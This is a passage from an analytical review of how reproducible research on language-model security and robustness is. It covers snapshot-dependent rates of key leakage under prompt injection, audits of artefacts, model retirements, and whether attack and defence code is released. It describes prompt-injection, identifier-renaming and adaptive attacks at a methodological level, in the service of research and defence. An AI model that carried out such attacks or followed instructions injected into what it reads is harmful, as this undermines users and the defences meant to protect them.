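The two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots date from November 2023 and January 2024, and the newer one leaked the key more than three times as often. With 1,000 attempts each, the approximate 95% intervals are

4.63% ± 1.96 × √(0.0463 × 0.9537 / 1,000) = 4.63% ± 1.30 points,

16.11% ± 1.96 × √(0.1611 × 0.8389 / 1,000) = 16.11% ± 2.28 points.

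To get the margin for the difference, one squares the two margins, adds them and takes the root:

11.48 ± √(1.30² + 2.28²) = 11.48 ± 2.62 points.

The difference is therefore between about 9 and 14 points, which chance alone can't plausibly explain. A paper that named the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either rate.

The GPT-4o results need more care because they come from only one success in 1,000 attempts (0.10%) for the August snapshot and two in 1,000 (0.20%) for the other. The formula above would give the August snapshot an interval from −0.10% to 0.30%, but a success rate can't be negative. Exact binomial intervals are 0.003% to 0.56% for one success and 0.02% to 0.72% for two. These intervals overlap almost completely, and three successes can't be split more evenly between two snapshots.

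The May snapshot's 1.01% is about ten successes. If the May and August snapshots were equally vulnerable, eleven successes would split at least as unevenly as ten to one only about 1.2% of the time. OpenAI probably made GPT-4o more resistant to these attacks between May and August 2024, though the evidence is weaker if this pair was picked because the gap looked large. The differences between the two GPT-4 snapshots and among the three GPT-4 Turbo snapshots could be due to chance.

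All these intervals treat the attempts as independent, but about 62 attempts use each type of attack. If one type went from never working to always working, the success rate would rise by 6.25 points, so two such types could account for the whole jump in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The intervals describe a repeat with the same 16 types. With other attacks, the January snapshot might be no weaker than the November one.

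In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hate speech. The model caught 82%, 41% or 62% of the hateful posts, depending on the version. The versions that caught fewer seemed to apply a stricter definition of hate speech, and one of them classed an abusive post about unvaccinated people as toxic rather than hateful. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger of leaving out a snapshot's date, because it included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sells under their own names. But the threshold for labelling code as vulnerable could similarly differ between versions of a model.

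### GitHub Copilot in 2021 and 2023

Products built on a model usually give researchers even less control over the version. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, originally ran on a version of Codex. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each written so that a careless completion would introduce a known type of security flaw. They found that about 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable, after checking most of them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for patterns associated with flaws.

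*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab et al., 2023) repeated the Python part of the original study with newer versions of Copilot and CodeQL. The share of vulnerable suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

The lower rate of insecure code in the later paper could have several causes besides the model having learned to write safer code. In February 2023 GitHub announced both a better Codex model for Copilot and a filter that blocks some insecure suggestions, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords. Either could have lowered the rate. The newer version of CodeQL may also detect flaws that the old one missed, or raise fewer false alarms. And because Pearce and colleagues had published their test programs, a later model could have been trained on them, along with discussions of what was wrong with the answers.

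A team could remove one of these uncertainties by running the newer CodeQL on the programs from 2021. If the vulnerable share stayed at 36.54%, the newer CodeQL would not explain the drop. The team could not separate the effect of the model from that of the filter, because Copilot's users can't run the 2021 model or switch off the 2023 filter. With two open-weight models, the team could test each one with and without the filter and compare all four results.

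The two studies do support the narrower conclusion that Copilot, as a product, suggested vulnerable code less often on these tasks in 2023 than in 2021, though it still did so more than a quarter of the time.

### Which models can researchers still call?

Most of the proprietary models in the robustness literature of 2023 and 2024 are no longer available. The dates below come from OpenAI and Anthropic and apply to their own APIs. The independent tracker endoflife.date also lists 23 October as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

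| Model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Shut down |
| GPT-4o | First snapshot shut down, the other two available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5, o3 | Available until 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | Available, with no shutdown date |
| Claude 3 Opus | Retired on 5 January 2026, available on request |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Retired on 28 October 2025 |
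| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Retired on 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Retired on 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Available until 22 January 2027 |

Another team can still repeat the renaming test that Spiess and colleagues ran on GPT-5.2, but it can't reproduce the most striking result of the snapshot experiment by Evertz and colleagues, the jump between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the ten snapshots in that experiment, only the last two versions of GPT-4o are still available, and their success rates are indistinguishable.

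Snapshots have lasted longer than some researchers feared. When OpenAI shut down Codex, AI as Normal Technology reported that the company maintained model snapshots for only three months, and called the prospects for reproducible research on the newer models "dim-to-nonexistent". But gpt-4-0314 remained available for three years. Anthropic's recent models have been available for less time, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasting about 14 months.

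The notice a provider gives before withdrawing a model can be shorter than the time it takes to publish a paper. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. It announced the end of GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 October 2026, only three months ahead. Peer review alone often takes that long, so a model may be retired between a study's submission and its publication.

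A model is sometimes still available after its retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own schedules, so a Claude model may remain available there after Anthropic has retired it. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, though few university groups can probably afford it. A provider can also remove a model from its consumer app before removing it from the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but stayed in the API. Anyone repeating a study that had used GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website then had to switch to the API, where the instructions given to the model may differ.

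When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it, so a study of a defence can lose the model it hardened as well as the original. If a team hardened GPT-3.5 Turbo against renamed variables, its hardened model was shut down with the original in October 2026. A second team can't easily train a replacement on a newer OpenAI model, because since May 2026 OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 6 January 2027 it will refuse new jobs from its remaining fine-tuning customers too.

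OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run model tests, to close on 30 November 2026. Any team that kept its only copy of a scoring set-up there needed to export it before then.

### Preserved weights

A company can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no similar promise.

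The commitment gives outside researchers no right to use the preserved models. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access "for ongoing and comparative studies", and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. That is plausible, because a company has to keep hardware ready for a model even if only a few people use it. But cost is a weaker objection to occasional access than to keeping every model permanently online. An old model could, for example, be loaded for a week each year so that researchers can book time on it.

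Claude 3 Opus is the one exception so far. Anthropic said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would keep the retired model in its app for paying users and offer API access on request. It intends to approve requests "liberally", but has not promised the same access to other retired models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers found its character compelling. Researchers who need an old model as a baseline for code studies might have chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, since many studies of coding agents used it.

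If Anthropic does reopen its archive, the weights will only partly settle whether an old result holds. A jailbreaking result may also depend on the filters, system prompt and serving software used at the time, and the commitment doesn't mention keeping those. But Anthropic or an evaluator working inside the company could use the weights to check whether the finding was roughly right, which nobody could do without them.

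### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

A government order can also take a model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval.

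Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had not published its legal basis. He thinks it probably relied on rules that let the department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect. He considers weights the clearest target for such rules. But API customers never receive the weights, and he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

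The dispute behind the order was about a robustness result. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. An independent team could have tested these claims by running the attack on Fable 5 and its competitors, but Fable 5 was offline during the suspension.

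The service had also changed when it returned on 1 July. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A team that used the same script to test Fable 5's programming on 11 June and 2 July might therefore have compared two models. The fallback could also distort results collected entirely in July. If renaming a variable affected whether the service passed a request to Opus 4.8, the measured drop in performance would partly reflect the difference between the two models.

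A team with an open-weight model on its own computers would not have lost access in this way. An earlier US rule put some model weights under export control, but it exempted weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The risk for proprietary models is hard to estimate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had still not published the framework or said which models it covered.

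## How often can published studies be reproduced?

Most attempts to reproduce a study fail because the code is missing or doesn't run. Even with working code, few outsiders can rerun an experiment on a model once its provider has retired it. Three audits show how common such problems are. Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun published software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, looked for faults in 640 papers and their artefacts. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 security papers for nine methodological mistakes. Only the first set out to compare new results with the published ones across a whole group of papers.

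### From 85 papers to five reruns

Angermeir and colleagues started with 78 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and seven from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering (ASE) conference, where they considered only papers with an artefact badge. OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of the 85 papers. Of those 69, 18 seemed at first inspection to have complete and working artefacts, but the researchers could get only five to run. Two of the five reproduced in part, and the other three did not reproduce at all.

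The team put each study in a container, a package that holds the code and the software it needs. It did not ask the original authors for help because it wanted an independent test. A team that only needs the result would write to the authors and might recover a missing script, so a persistent team could probably get more than five studies running.

The researchers ran each study up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500. They then used the Bayesian bootstrap to estimate the range of results that the study normally produces. They gave each run a random weight, calculated the weighted percentiles, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged each percentile across the repetitions. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the 95% interval, and they counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within that interval.

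| Study | What the models did | Runs and cost | Published figures inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and others | Translated programs into other languages | 15 runs, $450 | None of 2 |
| Ahmed and others | Summarised code in English | 30 runs, $30 | None |
| Siddiq and others | Wrote regular expressions | 30 runs, $30 | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou and others | Looked for vulnerable functions | 30 runs, $36 | Two thirds |
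| Xiao and others | Extracted patterns from log files | 30 runs, $40 | 25 of 32 |

The five reruns together cost about $590, so API fees were not the main obstacle. None of the five studies tested robustness to altered inputs, though two concern security.

The more the reruns vary, the wider the interval and the easier it is for a published score to fall inside it. In the log-file study, one published score of 0.857 fell outside because the lowest rerun gave 0.862, a difference that hardly matters in practice. In the vulnerability study, a published precision of 75.2% passed because the interval ran from 53.1% to 81.5%. "Reproduced in part" therefore describes two quite different outcomes. Nearly all of the log-file results were almost unchanged, while some of the vulnerability results varied so much that it was hard to show the published figures were wrong.

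### A drop of 28 points in code translation

Pan and others reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, averaged over several target languages. In 15 reruns, the median was 51.9%, with a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the published figure was 85.5%, and the 95% interval in the reruns was 50.1% to 54.5%. The best single rerun reached 56% for Python and 55% for Go, so random variation between runs can't explain the gap.

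There are at least three other explanations. First, the audit may have tested a different snapshot from the one Pan and others used, because the paper named the model only as GPT-4 and the auditors used gpt-4-0613. Second, the artefact did not include a ready-made environment for running programs in all five languages, so the auditors built one from the version numbers in the paper. If programs in one target language failed to compile in that environment, the average over all languages would fall. Third, the original figure could be wrong.

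The snapshot could matter simply because of formatting. gpt-4-0613 is the snapshot that often put formatting marks around its code, and the scoring script may not have removed them. Angermeir and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. If the original translations still exist, running them in the rebuilt environment would help tell the explanations apart. A score near 80% would rule out the environment and point to the model as the cause, while a score near 52% would suggest that the environment or the original scoring caused the difference.

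The summarisation study shows how a changed model can affect a conclusion as well as a score. Ahmed and others had proposed adding information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns with a January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, this information still improved the Java summaries slightly but made the Python and PHP summaries worse.

### Two security studies

A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and a badly written one can be a security flaw. If a program uses the pattern `(a+)+$` to check a string of many `a`s followed by a `b`, it may try every way of dividing the `a`s into groups before the match fails. Each extra `a` doubles the number of ways, so an attacker can freeze the program with a short input. This attack is called regular expression denial of service (ReDoS).

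Siddiq, who later led the 640-paper audit, had worked with others to measure how often models write such patterns. They reported using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their code did not specify the version, and Angermeir and colleagues ran the January 2024 one. The artefact also lacked the scoring code, so Angermeir's team rebuilt it from the documentation.

Of the five figures that reproduced, four were measures of vulnerability. For example, one detection tool had flagged 0.28% of single answers as vulnerable, which is within the interval of 0.25% to 0.43%. Measures of correctness reproduced less well. The published share of single answers equivalent to the reference pattern was 11.8%, above the interval of 7.5% to 9.2%. Some of the misses were small. One vulnerability figure, 6.20%, was just above its interval's upper limit of 6.09%.

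Angermeir and colleagues note that the figures that failed to reproduce still showed the same trends, such as better results with ten attempts than with one. That trend is weak evidence, because the expected value of this measure, like that of pass@k, can't fall with more attempts, whatever the model.

Zhou and others asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find vulnerable functions in C and C++ code. The auditors repeated eight of the prompt setups with GPT-3.5. In one of them, precision (the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%.

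When a model flags very few functions, precision can change a lot between runs while accuracy barely changes. Suppose a test has 200 functions, half of them vulnerable, and the model flags 12. If 9 of the 12 are vulnerable, precision is 75% and accuracy is (9 + 97)/200, or 53%. If only 6 are, both are 50%. A paper based on one or two runs of this set-up could easily report that a defence had raised precision from 60% to 75% when the defence had no effect.

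### Why 13 artefacts didn't run

The audit lists the problems it met in the 18 papers that had looked fit to rerun. Some papers had several.

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of other software | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that could not be executed | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
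| Another online service that no longer worked | 1 |

The audit's table lists five studies that used retired models, although its text gives the number as "at least four". Two of the five still ran, because only part of each experiment needed the retired model. The other three are among the 13 studies that didn't run. Two of those three also had errors in their code, and the third depended on the online service in the last row. If OpenAI had kept every model available, at least ten of the 13 would still have failed, and perhaps all 13.

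Many of the original 85 papers never reached this stage. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 came with too little to recover the experiment. Eight identified the model only by a general name such as "ChatGPT", and only 29 gave the temperature.

Software engineering had reproducibility problems before it used language models. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 hours trying to run 100 artefacts from ICSE papers on all subjects, published between 2015 and 2024. Forty ran completely, and 14 of those reproduced the original results. One failed with a division-by-zero error, which took five hours to trace to a command that lacked the option for using the graphics card.

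These figures provide a rough baseline for Angermeir and colleagues' result. If artefacts from language-model studies reproduced at the same rate of 14%, the chance that none of 18 would do so is

(1 − 0.14)^18 ≈ 0.07.

Reproducing none of the 18 papers would therefore be unlikely but not astonishing, even if language models made no difference. The comparison can't show much more than that, because the two teams used different rules for deciding whether results matched, and a published figure rarely falls inside a narrow interval by chance.

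Security research that uses language models has similar problems. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined 104 papers in which models or agents reproduce, exploit or repair known software vulnerabilities. Artefacts for 59 of the papers were publicly accessible. Chen ran 18 of these artefacts; 10 finished as supplied, and one more finished after Chen installed the software it needed. Missing lists of required software were a common cause of failure, and some artefacts depended on outside services or datasets. Two other artefacts expired between Chen's first check and the attempt to download them, because they were still on a site meant for anonymous peer review.

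### Seven kinds of fault in 640 papers

Siddiq and colleagues covered far more papers by inspecting artefacts instead of rerunning whole experiments. They looked for seven kinds of "reproducibility smell", after programmers' use of "smell" for a sign of trouble in code. Two of the researchers, both experienced artefact reviewers, read each paper and opened its repository.

| Kind of fault | Typical signs | Share of papers |
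|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | Proprietary API, unclear or restrictive licence | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code, dead link, missing scripts | 35.5% |
| Versioning | No exact version of the model, data or software | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software or hardware | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing weights, prompts or generation settings | 9.2% |
| Data | Unavailable or poorly described dataset | 8.0% |
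| Documentation | Missing or vague instructions | 3.6% |
| None of these | | 13.3% |

The true share of papers without a fault is probably even lower than 13.3%. The audit defines a missing prompt as a model fault, but it counts only 59 papers with model faults and lists 199 that did not give their exact prompts. It is stricter about links, reporting that 19 of the 477 it examined were broken or private and 64 led to incomplete or unusable artefacts.

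The share of papers with code faults fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 22.8% in 2024, then rose to 31.4% in 2025. The share with versioning faults rose from 12.5% in 2022 to about 40% in both 2024 and 2025. The share with access and legal faults rose from 28.7% in 2023 to 49.6% in 2024, then fell to 40.2% in 2025.

The sample changed at the same time. Siddiq and colleagues took their older papers from an earlier literature review, which included preprints and less selective venues, but took the later papers from only three leading conferences. Those conferences encourage authors to share code, which could explain some of the apparent improvement in code faults. The rise in versioning faults is harder to explain this way and is probably real, since one would expect papers at leading conferences to be more careful.

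### Mistakes in security papers

Evertz and colleagues studied 72 papers that either test the security of language models or use the models for security work, such as finding vulnerabilities. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one of the nine mistakes.

The most common problem was failing to identify the model precisely. Besides the 53 papers already mentioned (73.6%), another nine identified it only in part, and they didn't discuss the problem either. Open-weight studies could also have this problem if they left out the commit hash or the level of quantisation. The omission matters for both open-weight and proprietary models, because in the same researchers' experiments the attack success rate changed with the snapshot and with the quantised file.

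Some of the other mistakes don't prevent reproduction. In 65.2% of the papers, the model's training data included, or probably included, some of the test data. A second team with the same model would get the same inflated score, so the result would be reproducible but misleading. In a third of the papers, some inputs were, or probably were, too long for the model, which then processed only part of them. A second team using the original scripts would repeat this error too.

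The 72 papers discuss only 15.7% of the mistakes that the reviewers found or thought likely. The audit shows that most of the papers lack information a second team would need to reproduce the results. It does not show how many attempts to reproduce them would fail, because Evertz and colleagues did not try to rerun all the studies.

### What artefact badges certify

The ACM's badges for artefacts come in three groups. "Artifacts Available" means the authors have placed the artefact in a permanent public archive, but doesn't certify that it is complete or runs. For "Artifacts Evaluated", reviewers check whether the artefact is documented, consistent, complete and possible to run. This badge has two levels, "Functional" and the more demanding "Reusable". "Results Validated" means a separate study has confirmed the paper's results. The ACM lets each conference decide how to review artefacts.

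In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, 18 papers had a badge. These only partly overlap with the 18 papers that the team tried to rerun. About half of the papers with a "Reusable" badge failed to meet its requirements a year later. Four had incomplete artefacts, three had artefacts that didn't work, and one lacked sufficient instructions.

The total is less certain. The audit reports 16 papers with the "Reusable" badge, but its counts by conference (all 11 badged ICSE papers and four of the seven ASE papers) add up to 15. It also mentions three papers with only the "Available" badge, which fits 15 as well. With 15 papers, the failure rate would be 53% (8 of 15) instead of 50%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

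Of the five studies that ran, three had an "Evaluated" badge. Only one of those three reproduced in part, as did one of the two without a badge. Five studies are too few to show whether badged papers reproduce more often. Most of the artefacts had not changed since the conferences, so either the reviewers missed the problems or the software the artefacts depend on had changed.

The 640-paper audit gives a larger comparison. Its tables for 2025 list 169 papers, 34 of them with badges. The figures for the other 135 come from subtracting those for papers with badges from the totals.

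| Fault, 2025 papers | With a badge (34) | Without a badge (135) |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | 18% | 46% |
| Code and execution | 21% | 34% |
| Versioning | 50% | 39% |

Only the difference in access and legal faults is too large to attribute to chance. Authors who apply for a badge have to put their artefact somewhere public, which may prompt them to add a licence. The badge doesn't seem to make them record exact versions, since half of the badged papers lacked them. An artefact without fixed versions can pass review and then fail months later, when a package it depends on has been updated.

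Papers on language models also get fewer badges than others. In *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025) counted badges at ICSE from 2023 to 2025 and found that 18.6% of the 177 papers that tested language models had the "Available" badge, compared with 41.4% of the rest. Nine of the 177 had links that no longer worked, and two of those nine had the badge.

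### Do open-weight studies reproduce better?

Researchers often cite Angermeir and colleagues' audit as evidence against proprietary models, sometimes inaccurately. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) says that none of 85 studies using OpenAI's models could be fully reproduced, but only 69 used those models, and the auditors reran five.

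The audit can't show that open-weight studies are more reproducible, because it included only papers that used an OpenAI model and so has no comparison group. Most of the failures it found, such as missing scripts, would also have made an open-weight study impossible to reproduce.

Proprietary models may have caused more problems among the five studies that ran. In at least three of them, the paper or its code left the model snapshot unclear, and in a fourth the auditors used a later snapshot than the paper named. The exception may be the log-file study, which specified a snapshot, according to the audit's table, and whose reproduction came closest to the published results. (The table also marks the summarisation study as specifying one, but according to the audit's text neither the paper nor its artefact did.) One study is very little evidence, but we would expect this pattern if changed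 models caused many of the differences.

Siddiq and colleagues say that the gap in reproducibility "mirrors the divide" between open and proprietary models. Their evidence is that access and versioning faults became more common after 2023, as did proprietary models. They didn't compare papers that used open models with papers that used proprietary ones. They also count reliance on a proprietary API as an access fault, which builds part of the link into their definition.

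Of the 230 papers with access and legal faults, 100 (43.5%) also had versioning faults, compared with 106 of the other 410 papers (25.9%). This suggests that researchers who use proprietary models are worse at recording versions. But access and legal faults also include missing licences, and both kinds of fault became more common in the same years, so the link may have another cause.

Several audits from 2026 provide more direct evidence, but none measures how often studies can be reproduced. Dong and colleagues used a language model to extract the models named in 74,029 papers on language processing. A proprietary model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appeared in 20,575 of them. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers used at least one model that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement, and 34.3% used at least one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every proprietary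 model used had been shut down. The shares are probably much higher now, since OpenAI shut down the last versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in October, and GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers.

These figures measure only whether a model is still available, and a study may be impossible to reproduce for other reasons. Only 14% of the mentions of proprietary models gave an exact snapshot, so a second team often can't tell which version to use even if the model is still available. Dong and colleagues did not check how many of the open-weight models in their sample were no longer on the Hub. In biomedicine, proprietary services made up 77.7% of the model citations that *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined.

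A model's retirement can also set a deadline for a reproduction. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated a study of how models fix bugs. The first two research questions alone took more than 3,000 API requests. During the work, Anthropic announced the retirement of one of the models, a snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the researchers had to finish all their runs on it before it became unavailable.

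Open weights remove that deadline, but they don't guarantee the same result. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) reran part of a study of vulnerability detection. The original system, Vul-RAG, gives a model notes on past vulnerabilities and then has it judge pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. A pair counts as correct only if both judgments are correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

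With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the original study had reported 26%, and Kaniewski and colleagues also got 26%, averaged over three runs. A score so close to guessing is not a hard one to match. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, also open-weight, the original score was 30% and the new one 22%. The model ran out of memory on 21 of the 586 pairs, even on eight data-centre GPUs, and the scoring left those pairs out. That can't explain the gap. If the model had judged all 21 correctly, the score would have been

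(0.22 × 565 + 21) / 586 ≈ 25%.

The original system reached its models through APIs, so the host may have served DeepSeek with different settings or a different version. If so, the original experiment was no easier to repeat than one on a proprietary model, even though DeepSeek's weights were open. Kaniewski and colleagues did not need to regenerate the notes, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written, because the original team had published them. The file remains usable even though OpenAI has shut that model down.

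The original Vul-RAG study also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Kaniewski and colleagues left out. Running all four models would have compared open and proprietary models more fairly than any of the audits did, because the same authors wrote the code for both kinds and a missing file would affect both equally. Williams and colleagues found 65 ICSE papers that used both kinds, so an auditor could rerun both within each paper and count how often each kind reproduces the published figures. Nobody appears to have done this, and for many of the 65 papers, the proprietary models can no longer be tested with the original snapshot.

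## Is attack and defence code released, and should it be?

In the audits of software engineering papers, missing or broken code prevented more reproductions than retired models did. Researchers who publish attacks sometimes withhold their code, because a script that measures how often a model fails can also help someone make it fail.

About three in five papers on the security of code models link to their code. When a paper doesn't, a capable person can usually rebuild the attack from the text, but the rebuilt version may be weaker than the original. A team that tests a model with it may then conclude that the model is safer than it is.

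### How many papers link to their code?

Chen and colleagues reviewed research on code-model security and looked for the code behind 68 papers from 2018 to August 2024, checking that each link was valid and public. They list repositories for 40 papers (59%).

| Subject | Papers | Papers with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a model's training | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Attacks through a model's input | 40 | 21 (53%) |
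| Defences | 13 | 10 (77%) |

Five of the papers with links propose both an attack and a defence, so the table counts them twice. Of the 56 attack papers, 35 (63%) have a link, a smaller share than among the defence papers. But there are only 13 defence papers, and if two fewer of them had links, their share would be no larger.

The difference between the two kinds of attack is harder to attribute to chance. Robustness studies need attacks through the input, such as ALERT's renaming, and nearly half of the papers on such attacks have no public code. The review doesn't explain why.

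Some of the 40 links may lead to the wrong code. A paper on code completion and a paper on malware detectors share a link to a repository called MalwareBackdoors. The review's list of datasets also links Devign, a collection of C functions, to a collection of Java bugs. Chen and colleagues don't mention running any of the code.

### How much old defence code still runs?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected as many working defences as they could for *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break them. They chose defences for image classifiers, an older and larger field than code models. These defences are meant to keep a classifier's answer correct when an attacker slightly changes the image.

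| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Nearly all papers uploaded to the preprint site arXiv in ten years | 612,495 |
| Possibly about attacks of this kind, according to a simple text classifier | Just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about defences, according to GPT-4o | 1,652 |
| Certainly defences, with public code, and different enough from one another | 211 |
| Code ran after a few hours of work | 46 |

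Only 22% of the 211 papers passed the last stage. Most of the others failed because their code needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The team also removed false positives and near-duplicates when it narrowed 1,652 papers to 211, so that drop doesn't show how many defence papers lack code.

Carlini and colleagues stress that a paper isn't wrong just because its code won't run. A team that cared about one particular defence would probably spend more than a few hours getting it to work. But a researcher who wants to compare a new defence with ten old ones can't spend a week on each, and may compare it only with the two or three that still run.

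### What each kind of release allows

| What the authors release | What a second team can do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code and the model's replies | Recount the successes, or apply a stricter judge | Test another model |
| Altered inputs | Give the same inputs to another model | Search for inputs that beat a new defence |
| Attack code and its settings | Run a new search against any model it can access | Test the authors' defence, if there was one |
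| Defence code or hardened weights | Design an attack against that defence | Check the original attack results |

Public attack code lets researchers put many models through the same test. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the example of AutoAttack, a public set of four attacks on image classifiers that needs no tuning. AutoAttack's developers ran it on more than 50 models with defences, without writing a new attack for each one. In all but one case they measured lower robustness than before, often by more than 10 percentage points.

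An attack's settings matter as well as its code. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), settings such as the search budget and the choice of attacking model materially affect how often jailbreaks succeed. Some papers vary these settings, but mostly to choose the best ones. A second team that has the code but not the settings may get a much lower success rate.

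With a defence's code, researchers can run a stricter test called an adaptive attack, which they design against that particular defence using knowledge of how it works. A defence can block every attack its authors tried and still fail against a slightly different one. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

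Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, found the same problem in a code-search model, which scores how similar each piece of code is to a programmer's query and lists the best matches first. Their attack renames the identifiers in unrelated code, without changing what the code does, so that the model ranks it highly. It raised the similarity scores that the open-weight model CodeT5+ gave this code by an average of 39.90 points on a 100-point scale.

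The researchers then retrained the model to resist the attack while keeping its ability to search. The old attack snippets now raised the score by only 4.00 points, 90% less than before the retraining. But when the researchers ran the attack again on the retrained model, the new snippets raised the score by 34.70 points, only 13% less than before.

A second version, trained only for robustness, limited the new attack's effect to 7.14 points. But it ranked the right code in its top five results for only 42.6% of queries, down from 88.0%. A team with only the old snippets could not have found the first version's weakness.

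Agents show a similar gap. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences on the open-weight model Qwen3-4B. Some defences had low attack success rates (ASRs) against a benchmark's fixed attacks, but ASRs of up to 50.0% against attacks that adjusted to the defence.

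Some newer defences work outside the model, for example by limiting what an agent may do. Their developers have sometimes attacked their own systems, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has yet run a standard, independent adaptive test across all of them. Most of their main results come from tests against attacks that predate the defence.

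Even an adaptive attack may not reveal a mistake in the test itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studied a guardrail that reads a piece of text before deciding whether to block a request. With the same attack, prompts, defence and judge, the guardrail gave a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending on which text the researchers gave it. A stronger attack would not have exposed this problem, and a second team needs the code that connects the defence to the test to find it.

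Publishing a defence can also help attackers. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for models that look up documents before they answer. The paper gives the first layer's rules and thresholds in full, and that layer fails against an attacker who has read them. But a defence that works only while its rules are secret is fragile, since employees can leak them and attackers can guess them. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works and keep only the keys secret.

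The case for releasing defence code is stronger than the case for releasing attack code. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper needs to break only one version of one model, whereas readers expect a defence to hold across many models and attacks. A defence's developers can't try every attack themselves, so other people need to be able to test it.

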